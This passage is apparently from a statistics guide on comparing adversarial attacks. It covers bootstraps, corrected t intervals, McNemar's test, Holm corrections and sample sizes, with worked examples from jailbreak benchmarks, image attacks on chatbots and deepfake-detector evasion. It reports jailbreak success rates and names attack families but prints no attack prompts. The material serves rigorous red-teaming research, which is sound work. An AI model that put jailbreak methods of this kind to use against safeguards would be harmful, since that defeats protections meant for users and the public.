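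The resampling should follow the structure of the experiment. Each training run belongs to one split, so runs are nested in splits, and the team draws splits first and then runs within each chosen split. If the team trains the same four architectures on every split, architectures and splits are crossed, so it draws the architectures once per resample and uses that draw in every split. Similarly, if three runs face the same 50 targets, the team draws the targets once per resample and uses that draw for all three runs. Drawing targets separately for each run would count one hard target as three separate pieces of evidence.

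Resampling a level doesn't always make sense. A team that picked four well-known architectures by hand can't treat them as a random sample of all architectures, and four would be too few for a bootstrap anyway. It is clearer to hold them fixed, report each one separately, and limit the claim to those four.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured what happens when a bootstrap leaves levels out. They studied AI agents that operate phone apps, but their data have the same layered structure as attack data. Their simulation had 15 apps with eight task types each. Every task type came in 27 versions, which differed in things like the app's data and appearance, and the agent tried each version three times. They based the amount of variation on real test results and repeated the simulated experiment 200 times.

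| Levels resampled | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Repeated tries only | 17% |
| Tries and versions | 56% |
| Tries, versions and task types | 95% |

A rough calculation shows why the shortest list did so badly. Each simulated experiment had 9,720 outcomes. If they were independent, the standard error of the overall success rate would be about half a percentage point. But the outcomes came from only 120 task types, whose success rates within an app had a standard deviation of about 25 points. That variation alone gives a standard error of about 2.3 points.

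The simulation added levels from the bottom up, so it can't show whether resampling task types alone would have been enough. The percentages also depend on how much task types differ, so they would be different for attacks. D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately and never resampled them, so even the 95% applies only to these apps.

In the same study, the usual formula worked badly for very small groups. With three tries per version, an agent often fails or succeeds every time, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. Its intervals covered a version's true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for Wilson intervals.

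*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) gives a good example of a bootstrap for attacks. The paper compares prompt formats for language models that grade other models' answers. For each combination of format and victim, three attacker models each ran six searches for a text that would mislead the grader. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each of the 18 searches on 60 new items.

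They then drew 10,000 resamples. For each one, they drew six searches per attacker model with replacement, then 60 items. They used the same items for both prompt formats, so unusually easy or hard items mostly cancelled out. The intervals therefore account for the uncertainty from drawing new searches and items, but only with these three attacker models, and each interval is for a single victim.

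For one victim and task, the success rates under two formats differed by 31.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 13.1 to 49.9. Each format had 1,080 outcomes, and treating them as independent would have given a margin of about four points either way instead of 18. The interval is wider mainly because some searches found a very effective text while others found almost nothing. With six searches per attacker model, even these intervals are probably slightly too narrow, for the same reason as with five splits.

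### Resampling within groups

A team that resamples splits can keep all the items in each chosen split, which is called a cluster bootstrap, or resample the items too, which is called a hierarchical bootstrap. The hierarchical version gives wider intervals because each split's average already contains some chance variation from its items, and resampling the items adds more.

Anglin compared the two versions on simulated texts by different people. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from person to person. Both versions included an invented person with one success and one failure. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%. With about three texts each, both were near 95%, and the hierarchical version was consistently above 95%. The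 hierarchical version therefore looks better for attacks with dozens of targets per split, provided there are enough splits.

A single success rate doesn't need a bootstrap to allow for groups. The team can reduce n in the Wilson formula instead. If each group has T items, it divides n by the design effect,

$$1+\mathrm{ICC}\times(T-1)$$

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For attack A, the five splits give an ICC of about 0.0025 and a design effect of 1.25, so the 500 tries carry as much information as 500/1.25 = 400 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further reduction when there are few groups. With five splits, the 400 is multiplied by (1.96/2.776)², which leaves about 200.

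The Wilson interval for A then runs from 38.3% to 51.9%, instead of 40.7% to 49.4%. A t interval on A's five success rates is nearly the same, at 38.1% to 51.9%. The Wilson interval is safer for rates near 0% or 100%, where the split results may be almost identical and the t interval can shrink to almost zero width.

### Resampling the choice of settings

If researchers choose an attack's settings by looking at its test results, an ordinary bootstrap of the chosen settings' results does not account for the luck involved in the choice. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem for prediction models by repeating the choice in every resample.

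The method also applies when a paper tries 36 attack settings on 100 requests and reports only the best one's success rate. A reader who has the outcomes for every setting and request can draw 100 requests with replacement, find the best setting on those, and score it on the requests that the draw missed, usually about 37. Averaging these scores over several hundred draws removes most of the bias from picking the best setting, and requires no new attacks or training. In tests on real data, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that their intervals were accurate or slightly too wide.

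A team that tunes on separate items doesn't need this correction. It is most useful for rechecking published results, and only if the outcomes for the rejected settings were released.

### Splits of one dataset overlap

Both the bootstrap and the t interval treat the five splits as independent, but all five are drawn from the same papers. Suppose the citation network has 500 papers, and each split uses 400 to train the victim and the other 100 as targets. Any two splits then share about 320 training papers and 20 targets. If the dataset contains many papers that suit attack A, every split will tend to favour A.

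The researchers who worked out the standard correction, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, point out that most tests for comparing learning algorithms ignore the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Let σ² be the variance of one split's result and ρ the correlation between the results of two splits. The variance of the average over K splits is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right)$$

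The team doesn't know σ², and its observed variance s² is too small on average. Correlated results lie closer together than independent ones, so s² averages only (1 − ρ)σ². Replacing σ² with s²/(1 − ρ) and simplifying gives

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

Nadeau and Bengio set ρ equal to the share of the data used for testing. The last term then becomes the number of test items divided by the number of training items:

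$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

With 80/20 splits, the ratio of test to training data is 0.25. For A and B, the corrected variance is 0.00025 × (0.2 + 0.25), which gives a standard error of 0.0106. Multiplying this by 2.776 gives a margin of 0.029, so the interval widens from 0.020–0.060 to 0.011–0.069. If the splits differ in size, the *corrected_resampled_ttest* function in the open-source package digimatchem uses the average ratio.

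In a longer working paper, Nadeau and Bengio report simulations of tests based on their new variance estimates. Unlike other tests available at the time, these tests didn't tend to find differences too readily, but they still detected real ones well.

The correction also limits how much more splits can narrow the interval. With 20 splits and the same s, the interval would be 0.022 to 0.058. Even with unlimited splits, the standard error would be 0.0079, because the ratio of 0.25 doesn't shrink as K grows.

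### How far to trust the correction

The value of ρ is assumed to equal the share of test items that two random splits have in common. This would be about right if shared test items were the main reason that results resemble each other. We can't confirm this from the data because, as Eve and colleagues explain, Nadeau and Bengio proved that no variance estimate in the standard family, built from the individual test losses and their products, is unbiased in general.

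Experiments by Eve and colleagues suggest that the assumption fits some models better than others. With 20% of the data in each test set, it implies that averaging 20 splits is as good as using a single test set 4.2 times as large. The measured figures were 4.1 and 4.3 for two simple models on simulated data, but above ten for some other models. The gains were largest for models that change a lot from one training set to the next, as neural networks often do, so the correction may be too cautious for these. The experiments measured only the noise from test items in one model's score at a time, so they don't show how large ρ is for a difference between two attacks.

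The formula also assumes that every item is used for either training or testing, which isn't true of many graph experiments. Ngo and colleagues use eight times as many nodes for testing as for training. Applying that ratio to the five differences would give an interval of −0.09 to 0.17, which is too wide to be useful. But their benchmark attacks only 50 of the test nodes per victim, so two splits may share far fewer targets than the formula assumes.

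In such cases, the team can count the targets its splits have in common and use that fraction as a rough value for ρ. If each split attacks 100 random papers out of 2,400, two splits share about four targets, and the interval for A and B becomes 0.018 to 0.062. This estimate still ignores the overlap in training papers. The fraction can be much higher when the team picks targets for a special property, since the ten best-connected papers in one split, for example, will often reappear in the next.

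The corrected interval accounts for variation between datasets of the same size only if they come from the same source. In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) distinguish the chance in how the data are divided from the chance in which data were collected. Averaging over many splits removes only the first. A team can capture the second by bootstrapping the whole dataset, then splitting each resample and training new models on it. This takes so much computing that Cai and colleagues developed a faster version, which estimates the variance from fewer repetitions.

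Bootstrapping the dataset would be practical for small image classifiers, as long as all copies of an image stay on the same side of the split. It is harder for a citation network because a duplicated paper would need duplicated links. A claim about citation networks in general requires testing on several networks, and the number of networks then matters more than the number of splits.

### Choosing a method

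The choice depends mainly on the highest level the claim extends to and on how many independent cases the team has at that level. The cases are splits or training runs for a claim about retrained victims, and requests for a claim about one fixed chatbot.

| Result | Interval |
|---|---|
| One success rate, independent items, fixed victim | Wilson |
| One success rate over several splits | Wilson with a reduced n |
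| Difference between attacks, splits of one dataset | t interval on the paired differences, corrected for overlap |
| Difference between attacks, fewer than about 20 independent groups | t interval on the paired differences |
| Difference between attacks, 20 or more independent groups | Percentile bootstrap of groups, then of items within them |
| Difference between attacks, fixed victim, 50 or more independent items | Percentile bootstrap of items, keeping A and B together |
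| Median or other unusual quantity | Percentile bootstrap |

The cut-offs of 20 and 50 are rules of thumb. BCa is a reasonable alternative for averages of skewed data, where André and colleagues found that it usually had better coverage than the percentile method. They also warn against relying on software defaults. SciPy, a popular Python library, uses BCa by default and also offers the "basic" bootstrap, which was usually the least reliable of the three methods they tested.

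A bootstrap of the difference fails if nearly all outcomes are the same, just as it does for a single rate. The team should then report the counts and a Wilson interval for each attack, and collect more items if it needs an interval for the difference.

The write-up should state the interval method, what the team resampled and what it held fixed. For A and B, it could read: "A's success rate was 4.0 percentage points higher than B's (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9; t interval on five paired differences, corrected for overlapping 80/20 splits; one citation network, one victim architecture and one setting per attack)."

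## Deciding whether one attack is better than another

The paired interval for the four-point gap between A and B, corrected for overlapping splits, is 1.1 to 6.9 points, so it excludes zero. Separate t intervals from the five splits do overlap, at 38% to 52% for A and 36% to 46% for B, but that overlap doesn't show that the gap is just chance.

The paired interval is narrower because the variation that both attacks share mostly cancels out. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two success rates across splits, and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the difference is

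$$s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

Here s_A is 5.6 points, s_B is 4.4 points and r is 0.98, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.6 points. If the team had run A and B on unrelated splits, r would be about zero and the standard deviation would be 7.1 points. The interval for the difference would then run from about −3 to 11 points.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test even when the results are independent. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, far below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out.

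With only five splits, the result also depends on the choice of test. The corrected t test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. A sign-flip test makes the weaker assumption that, if the attacks are equally good, each split's difference is as likely to favour B as A. It tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, checks every combination when there are 12 or fewer differences.

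Attack A won on all five splits. The signs of five differences can combine in 32 ways, and only two of these (all plus and all minus) are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. This is the lowest possible p-value with five splits, however large the gap between the attacks. With six splits, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

### McNemar's test

For a claim about one fixed victim, the team can compare the attacks item by item. Suppose it tries both attacks on the same 200 items:

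| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 70 | 30 |
| A fails | 14 | 86 |

Attack A succeeds on 100 of 200 items (50%) and B on 84 (42%). Only A succeeds on 30 items, and only B on 14. McNemar's test uses only these 44 items. If the attacks were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favour A or B, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.023.

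*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, uses this exact version of the test. It notes that pairing makes the test more powerful because both models face items of the same difficulty. An approximation works well when there are many disagreements. If b and c are the numbers of items on which only A and only B succeed, the test statistic, as given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

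$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For 30 and 14 this is 5.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.024.

The gap needs an interval too. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 3.3 points, so the 95% interval for the eight-point gap is about 1.6 to 14.4 points. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 100 successes in 200 with 84 in 200 and give a p-value of about 0.11. The same data would then look inconclusive.

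The p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. If the same 44 disagreements had come from 2,000 items, the p-value would still be 0.023, but the gap would be only 0.8 points.

McNemar's test also assumes independent items, so three attempts on one image can't count as three images. In the running example, if A alone succeeded on 40 of the 500 items and B alone on 20, the test would give a p-value of about 0.01. But to make a claim about newly trained victims, you still need the five differences between splits.

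### Three studies from 2026

In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce an attack on deepfake detectors in which language models choose and combine several ways of altering an image. They compared it with 12 other attacks on 713 low-quality fake images. The main victim was a transformer that the attack never queried. They ran every attack on each image with three seeds and counted a success if at least two runs fooled the victim, so each attack had one outcome per image, or 713 in total, rather than 2,139.

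ARMOR++ succeeded on 44.3% of images (confidence interval 40.7% to 48.0%), and its predecessor, ARMOR, on 39.6% (36.1% to 43.2%). These intervals overlap, but a paired comparison favors ARMOR++. ARMOR++ alone succeeded on 74 images and ARMOR alone on 40, which gives a p-value of 0.002 and a confidence interval of 1.9 to 7.7 percentage points for the difference in success rates.

Majority voting can exaggerate the gap between two attacks. If every image had a 45% chance of success per run under one attack and 40% under the other, taking the majority outcome of three runs would give average success rates of 43% and 35%. Averaging the three outcomes for each image would keep the gap at five points.

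The test suggests that ARMOR++'s lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead could still come from unequal resources. ARMOR++ used three surrogates and about 13,400 surrogate calls per image, while ARMOR used two surrogates and about 9,500 calls. When ARMOR++ was limited to two surrogates, it scored 42.1%, and its lead shrank by nearly half. Its listed settings also appear to let it change pixels by up to 16/255, twice the limit given for most of the other attacks, although the paper describes the limits as matched.

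Korgialas and colleagues ran paired tests only for this victim and these images. On a second victim and on high-quality images, ARMOR++ led ARMOR by 2.8 to 3.8 points. They call this ordering consistent but don't claim that the differences are significant.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests an attack called VISTA, which alters an image so that a chatbot describes a different scene. VISTA-Victim queries the victim 121 times per image while building the attack. VISTA-Proxy, like the two older attacks in the table, doesn't query it at all. The table shows each attack's success rate on 100 pairs of images.

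| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 97 | 85 | 70 |

VISTA-Victim has the highest rate on all three victims, but on GPT-5 and Gemini it leads the best older attack by only one image. A one-item gap always gives a p-value of 1 in the exact McNemar test. A five-item gap can't be significant either, because the p-value is 0.06 even when the attacks disagree on only those five items. With 100 items, the team therefore can't confirm any gap smaller than six points.

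The study reports separate Wilson intervals and no paired tests, and advises caution about the one-point leads. Another reason for caution is that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose one of VISTA's settings from seven options by comparing results on the same three victims. On GPT-5, the success rate varied from about 57% to 97% across the options, so the choice alone could easily account for a one-point lead. The choice can't account for the lead on Claude, where even the worst option scored about 57%.

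In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) instead use pairing to measure the effect of jailbreaks. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight chatbots, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Both conditions use the same requests and chatbots, so this 7.6-point increase doesn't come from a harder or easier set of requests. It could still partly reflect a judge that makes more mistakes on rewritten requests.

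This design compares attacked requests with plain ones, not one attack with another. Subtracting the same baseline from two attacks doesn't change the gap between them. For example, role-play attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time, but the benchmark gives no confidence interval or paired test for the 2.9-point gap. Testing it would require comparing the two attacks on the same requests. Because all eight chatbots receive the same requests, the test would also have to resample whole requests rather than individual responses.

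### Correcting for many comparisons

A new attack is usually compared with several older ones, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. If a team runs 12 independent tests and none of the attacks really differ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences.

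To apply Holm's correction to m tests, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, the team raises it to match. With four comparisons, the result might be:

| Comparison | Original p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| A and C | 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 |
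| A and D | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| A and E | 0.040 | 1 | 0.060 |

All four original values are below 0.05, but only the first two comparisons remain significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first would.

In *ARMOR++*, the comparison with ARMOR had the largest p-value of the 12, so Holm's correction left it at 0.002 despite the 11 easier comparisons. The Bonferroni correction would have raised it to 0.023.

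Confidence intervals, like p-values, need adjusting when there are several comparisons. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared four pairs of models. For Gemini and Grok, the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.104 after Holm's correction. The bootstrap interval for the same difference, 0.4 to 3.9 points, still excluded zero because the researchers had not adjusted it. A simple solution for four comparisons is to report 98.75% intervals, which divide the 5% error rate equally among the comparisons.

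The team also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* corrected for 19 tests, including six that appear only in the supplement. Testing four attacks on three victims with two definitions of success gives 24 results to choose from, even if the paper discusses only the best one.

The definition of success can change which attack wins. In the VISTA study, an attack succeeds if the victim's description of the altered image is similar enough to its description of the intended scene. The study also counts how often the description matches at least two of three keywords, and by that measure M-Attack beat VISTA-Victim on GPT-5 by 63% to 39%. The team comparing A and B can avoid this ambiguity by naming one main measure in its dated file and labelling the others exploratory.

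### How certain is a ranking?

Attacks next to each other in a table sorted by success rate may be practically tied. The bootstrap can show how stable the order is. The team ranks all the attacks on each resample of the items, and the middle 95% of an attack's ranks gives the 95% interval for its rank. If the claim is about new victims, the team resamples the splits before resampling the items.

Bootstrapping the attacks' ranks can give false confidence when there are only a few splits. Attack A beat B on all five splits, so it ranks first in every resample. The interval for its rank would therefore run from first to first, even though the sign-flip test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.06.

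The bootstrap can also mislead when two attacks are truly tied, because a small accidental lead in the data carries over into the resamples. A more cautious method uses pairwise tests with Holm's correction. An attack's best possible rank is one plus the number of attacks that significantly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of attacks minus the number it significantly beats. For example, if one of seven attacks significantly beats three others and significantly loses to none, its rank is between first and fourth.

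### When the winner depends on the victim

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten jailbreaks on 200 harmful questions. A response's score is the share of key details from a prepared list that appear in the response. The table compares two of the attacks on the 180 questions in the main set.

| Victim | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7% | 13.9% | −13.3 |
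| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.7% | 11.4% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.7% | 14.7% | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9% | 13.9% | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7% | 15.2% | 22.5 |
| Mean | 19.7% | 13.8% | 5.9 |

GPTFuzzer leads on average and on three of the five victims. But a t interval for the five differences runs from about −16 to 27 points, so these results can't show which attack would do better on chatbots in general. The interval also assumes the five models were sampled at random, but they were hand-picked.

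The table is more useful to someone with a particular victim in mind. GPTFuzzer is the better choice against GPT-4 Turbo, and PAIR is better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who doesn't know the victim and wants to avoid a complete failure would also prefer PAIR, which never scores below 11%. When the better attack depends on the victim, the team should report a result for each victim and say which attack each kind of attacker would prefer.

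Sometimes an attack is clearly better on one victim while the results on the others are undecided. VISTA-Proxy leads the best older attack by 44 points on Claude and trails it by three points on both GPT-5 and Gemini. The three-point gaps are too small to be significant with 100 items, so it would be misleading to summarize the results as one win and two losses.

To claim that an attack's lead over another depends on the victim, the team has to test whether the lead differs between victims. A significant lead on one victim and a non-significant lead on another don't prove this. Suppose attack A leads by 8 points on the first victim and by 5 on the second, each with a standard error of 3.3 points. Only the first lead is significant. But if the victims faced separate items, the difference between the two leads is 3 points with a standard error of 4.7, which could easily be chance.

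An average over victim models can hide large differences between them. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised unsafe responses by 7.6 points overall, but by about 21 points on the three smaller models. The average change on the five larger models must therefore have been close to zero.

Studies with many surrogates and victims need a different kind of standard error. In the deepfake study, each of the 60 detectors appears in 118 of the surrogate-victim pairs. One unusual detector can therefore affect many results at once. The researchers used a jackknife: they removed one detector and all its pairs, recalculated the result, and repeated this for each detector. If θ₁ to θ₆₀ are the recalculated results and θ̄ is their mean, the standard error is

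$$\sqrt{\frac{59}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}$$

### How many items a comparison needs

A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real gap of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. If each attack faces its own independent items, the number of items per attack is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 50%, the team needs about 1,560 items per attack.

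If both attacks face the same items, the number depends on how often they disagree. With ψ for the share of items on which exactly one attack succeeds, and d for the gap, the formula is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{d^2}$$

In the McNemar example, the attacks disagreed on 22% of items. If A alone had succeeded on 40 of 500 items and B alone on 20, they would have disagreed on 12%. The unpaired column in this table assumes that the weaker attack succeeds 45% of the time.

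| Gap | Unpaired, per attack | Paired, 40% disagreement | Paired, 22% | Paired, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,730 | 7,840 | 4,310 | 2,350 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 1,250 | 690 | 380 |
| 10 points | 390 | 310 | 170 | 90 |

Detecting a gap half as large between two attacks' success rates takes four times as many items. The team can run a small trial on its development items to estimate how often the two attacks' outcomes differ on the same item. If it plans 12 comparisons and wants 80% power even for the one that faces Holm's strictest threshold, it needs about 75% more items than for a single comparison. These numbers apply only when the victim model is fixed.

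Huang and colleagues justify GuidedBench's 200 questions with a resampling analysis. They drew samples of 10 to 200 questions, 1,000 at each size, and measured the width of the 95% interval for each attack's score. At 200 questions, the average width was 6.2 points. They argue that 200 questions are enough because the gaps between attacks typically exceed 10 points and adding more would bring diminishing returns.

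The benchmark's own results don't support the first part of the argument. The six attacks that don't need the victim's weights averaged 19.7%, 13.8%, 12.4%, 8.7%, 6.2% and 2.6%. Attacks next to each other in this ranking are less than six points apart, and only four of the 15 possible pairs differ by more than 10 points. An interval 6.2 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the attacks' errors were independent, the benchmark would have 80% power to detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. By the same rough calculation, PAIR and DRA, in second and third place, would swap places in about a quarter of resamples. Comparing attacks question by question would probably make smaller gaps detectable, but the analysis considered one attack at a time.

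Diminishing returns don't show that a sample is large enough. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so at any size, each added question narrows the interval less than the one before. Going from 200 to 800 questions would still halve the width.

Other teams also can't assume that 200 items will give them an interval of 6.2 points. GuidedBench allows partial scores, and most of its scores are low, which both reduce the variation. If each attempt is scored only as a success or failure and 45% succeed, the interval from 200 items is about 14 points wide.

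### What to publish

The most useful thing a team can publish is a table with one row per attempt. Each row should list the attack, victim model, data split, seeds, item number and outcome, and the item numbers should be the same for every attack.

| Material | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outcome of every try | Run paired tests and bootstraps, or exclude certain items |
| Lists of items in each split | Test a new attack on the same data |
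| Seeds for training and attacks | Repeat a run, and tell repeated runs from new items |
| Model versions and dates of calls | Check whether a victim changed during the experiment |
| Judge's version, instructions and raw outputs | Apply a stricter test of success |
| Results for every setting tried | Estimate how much the choice of setting helped |

Files of raw results are small and save other researchers a lot of work. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* includes the raw scores of all 19 models it tested, so anyone can recompute its tables without running a model. Korgialas and colleagues promise to release per-image predictions for every success rate they report, which would let readers run the paired tests missing from the paper.

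Raw judge scores matter because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close each case was to the threshold. VISTA-Victim's success rate on GPT-5 falls from 97% to 69% when the required similarity score rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The study reports this check only for VISTA-Victim, so readers can't tell whether the older attacks' success rates would fall by as much.

Publishing everything can be unsafe. Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons benchmark's jailbreak names, rewritten requests and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers can't train their models on the test. Authorised auditors can inspect the full records. This is reasonable for working attacks, but a paired test doesn't need the text of any request. A team could still publish outcomes under random item numbers and attack codes, with broad categories where these are safe to reveal.

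### When a paper gives only percentages

A reader can often work out the counts behind a percentage. In the MLCommons benchmark, each hazard category has 24 requests, each sent to eight chatbots, so each category's baseline comes from 192 responses. The reported 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore three unsafe responses. Treating the 192 responses as independent gives a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 4.5%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the responses share only 24 requests.

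With counts for two attacks, the reader can run an unpaired test. *evalci* includes such tests for when only overall scores are public. If both attacks were run on the same items, the unpaired test is usually too cautious, because attacks tend to succeed on the same easy items. A paper that lists success rates for each split is more helpful, because the reader can subtract one attack's rate from the other's on each split and calculate a paired t interval from the differences.

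Even without outcomes for each item, the reader can find the lowest and highest p-values that McNemar's test could give. If b is the number of items on which only A succeeds and c is the number on which only B succeeds, then b − c equals A's total successes minus B's. c can't be larger than B's successes or A's failures, whichever is smaller. The p-value is lowest when c is zero and highest when c is as large as possible.

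Suppose a paper reports only that attack A succeeded on 50% of 200 items and attack B on 42%. Then the number of items on which only A succeeded (b) is 16 more than the number on which only B succeeded (c), but c can be anything from 0 to 84. Depending on c, the p-value could be as low as 0.00003 or as high as 0.27, so the percentages alone aren't enough to decide whether A is better.

On Claude, VISTA-Victim succeeds on 70 of 100 image pairs and FOA-Attack succeeds on 20 of the same 100, so c, the number of pairs where only FOA-Attack succeeds, is at most 20. Even in the worst case, where the two attacks never succeed on the same pair, the p-value is below one in a million.
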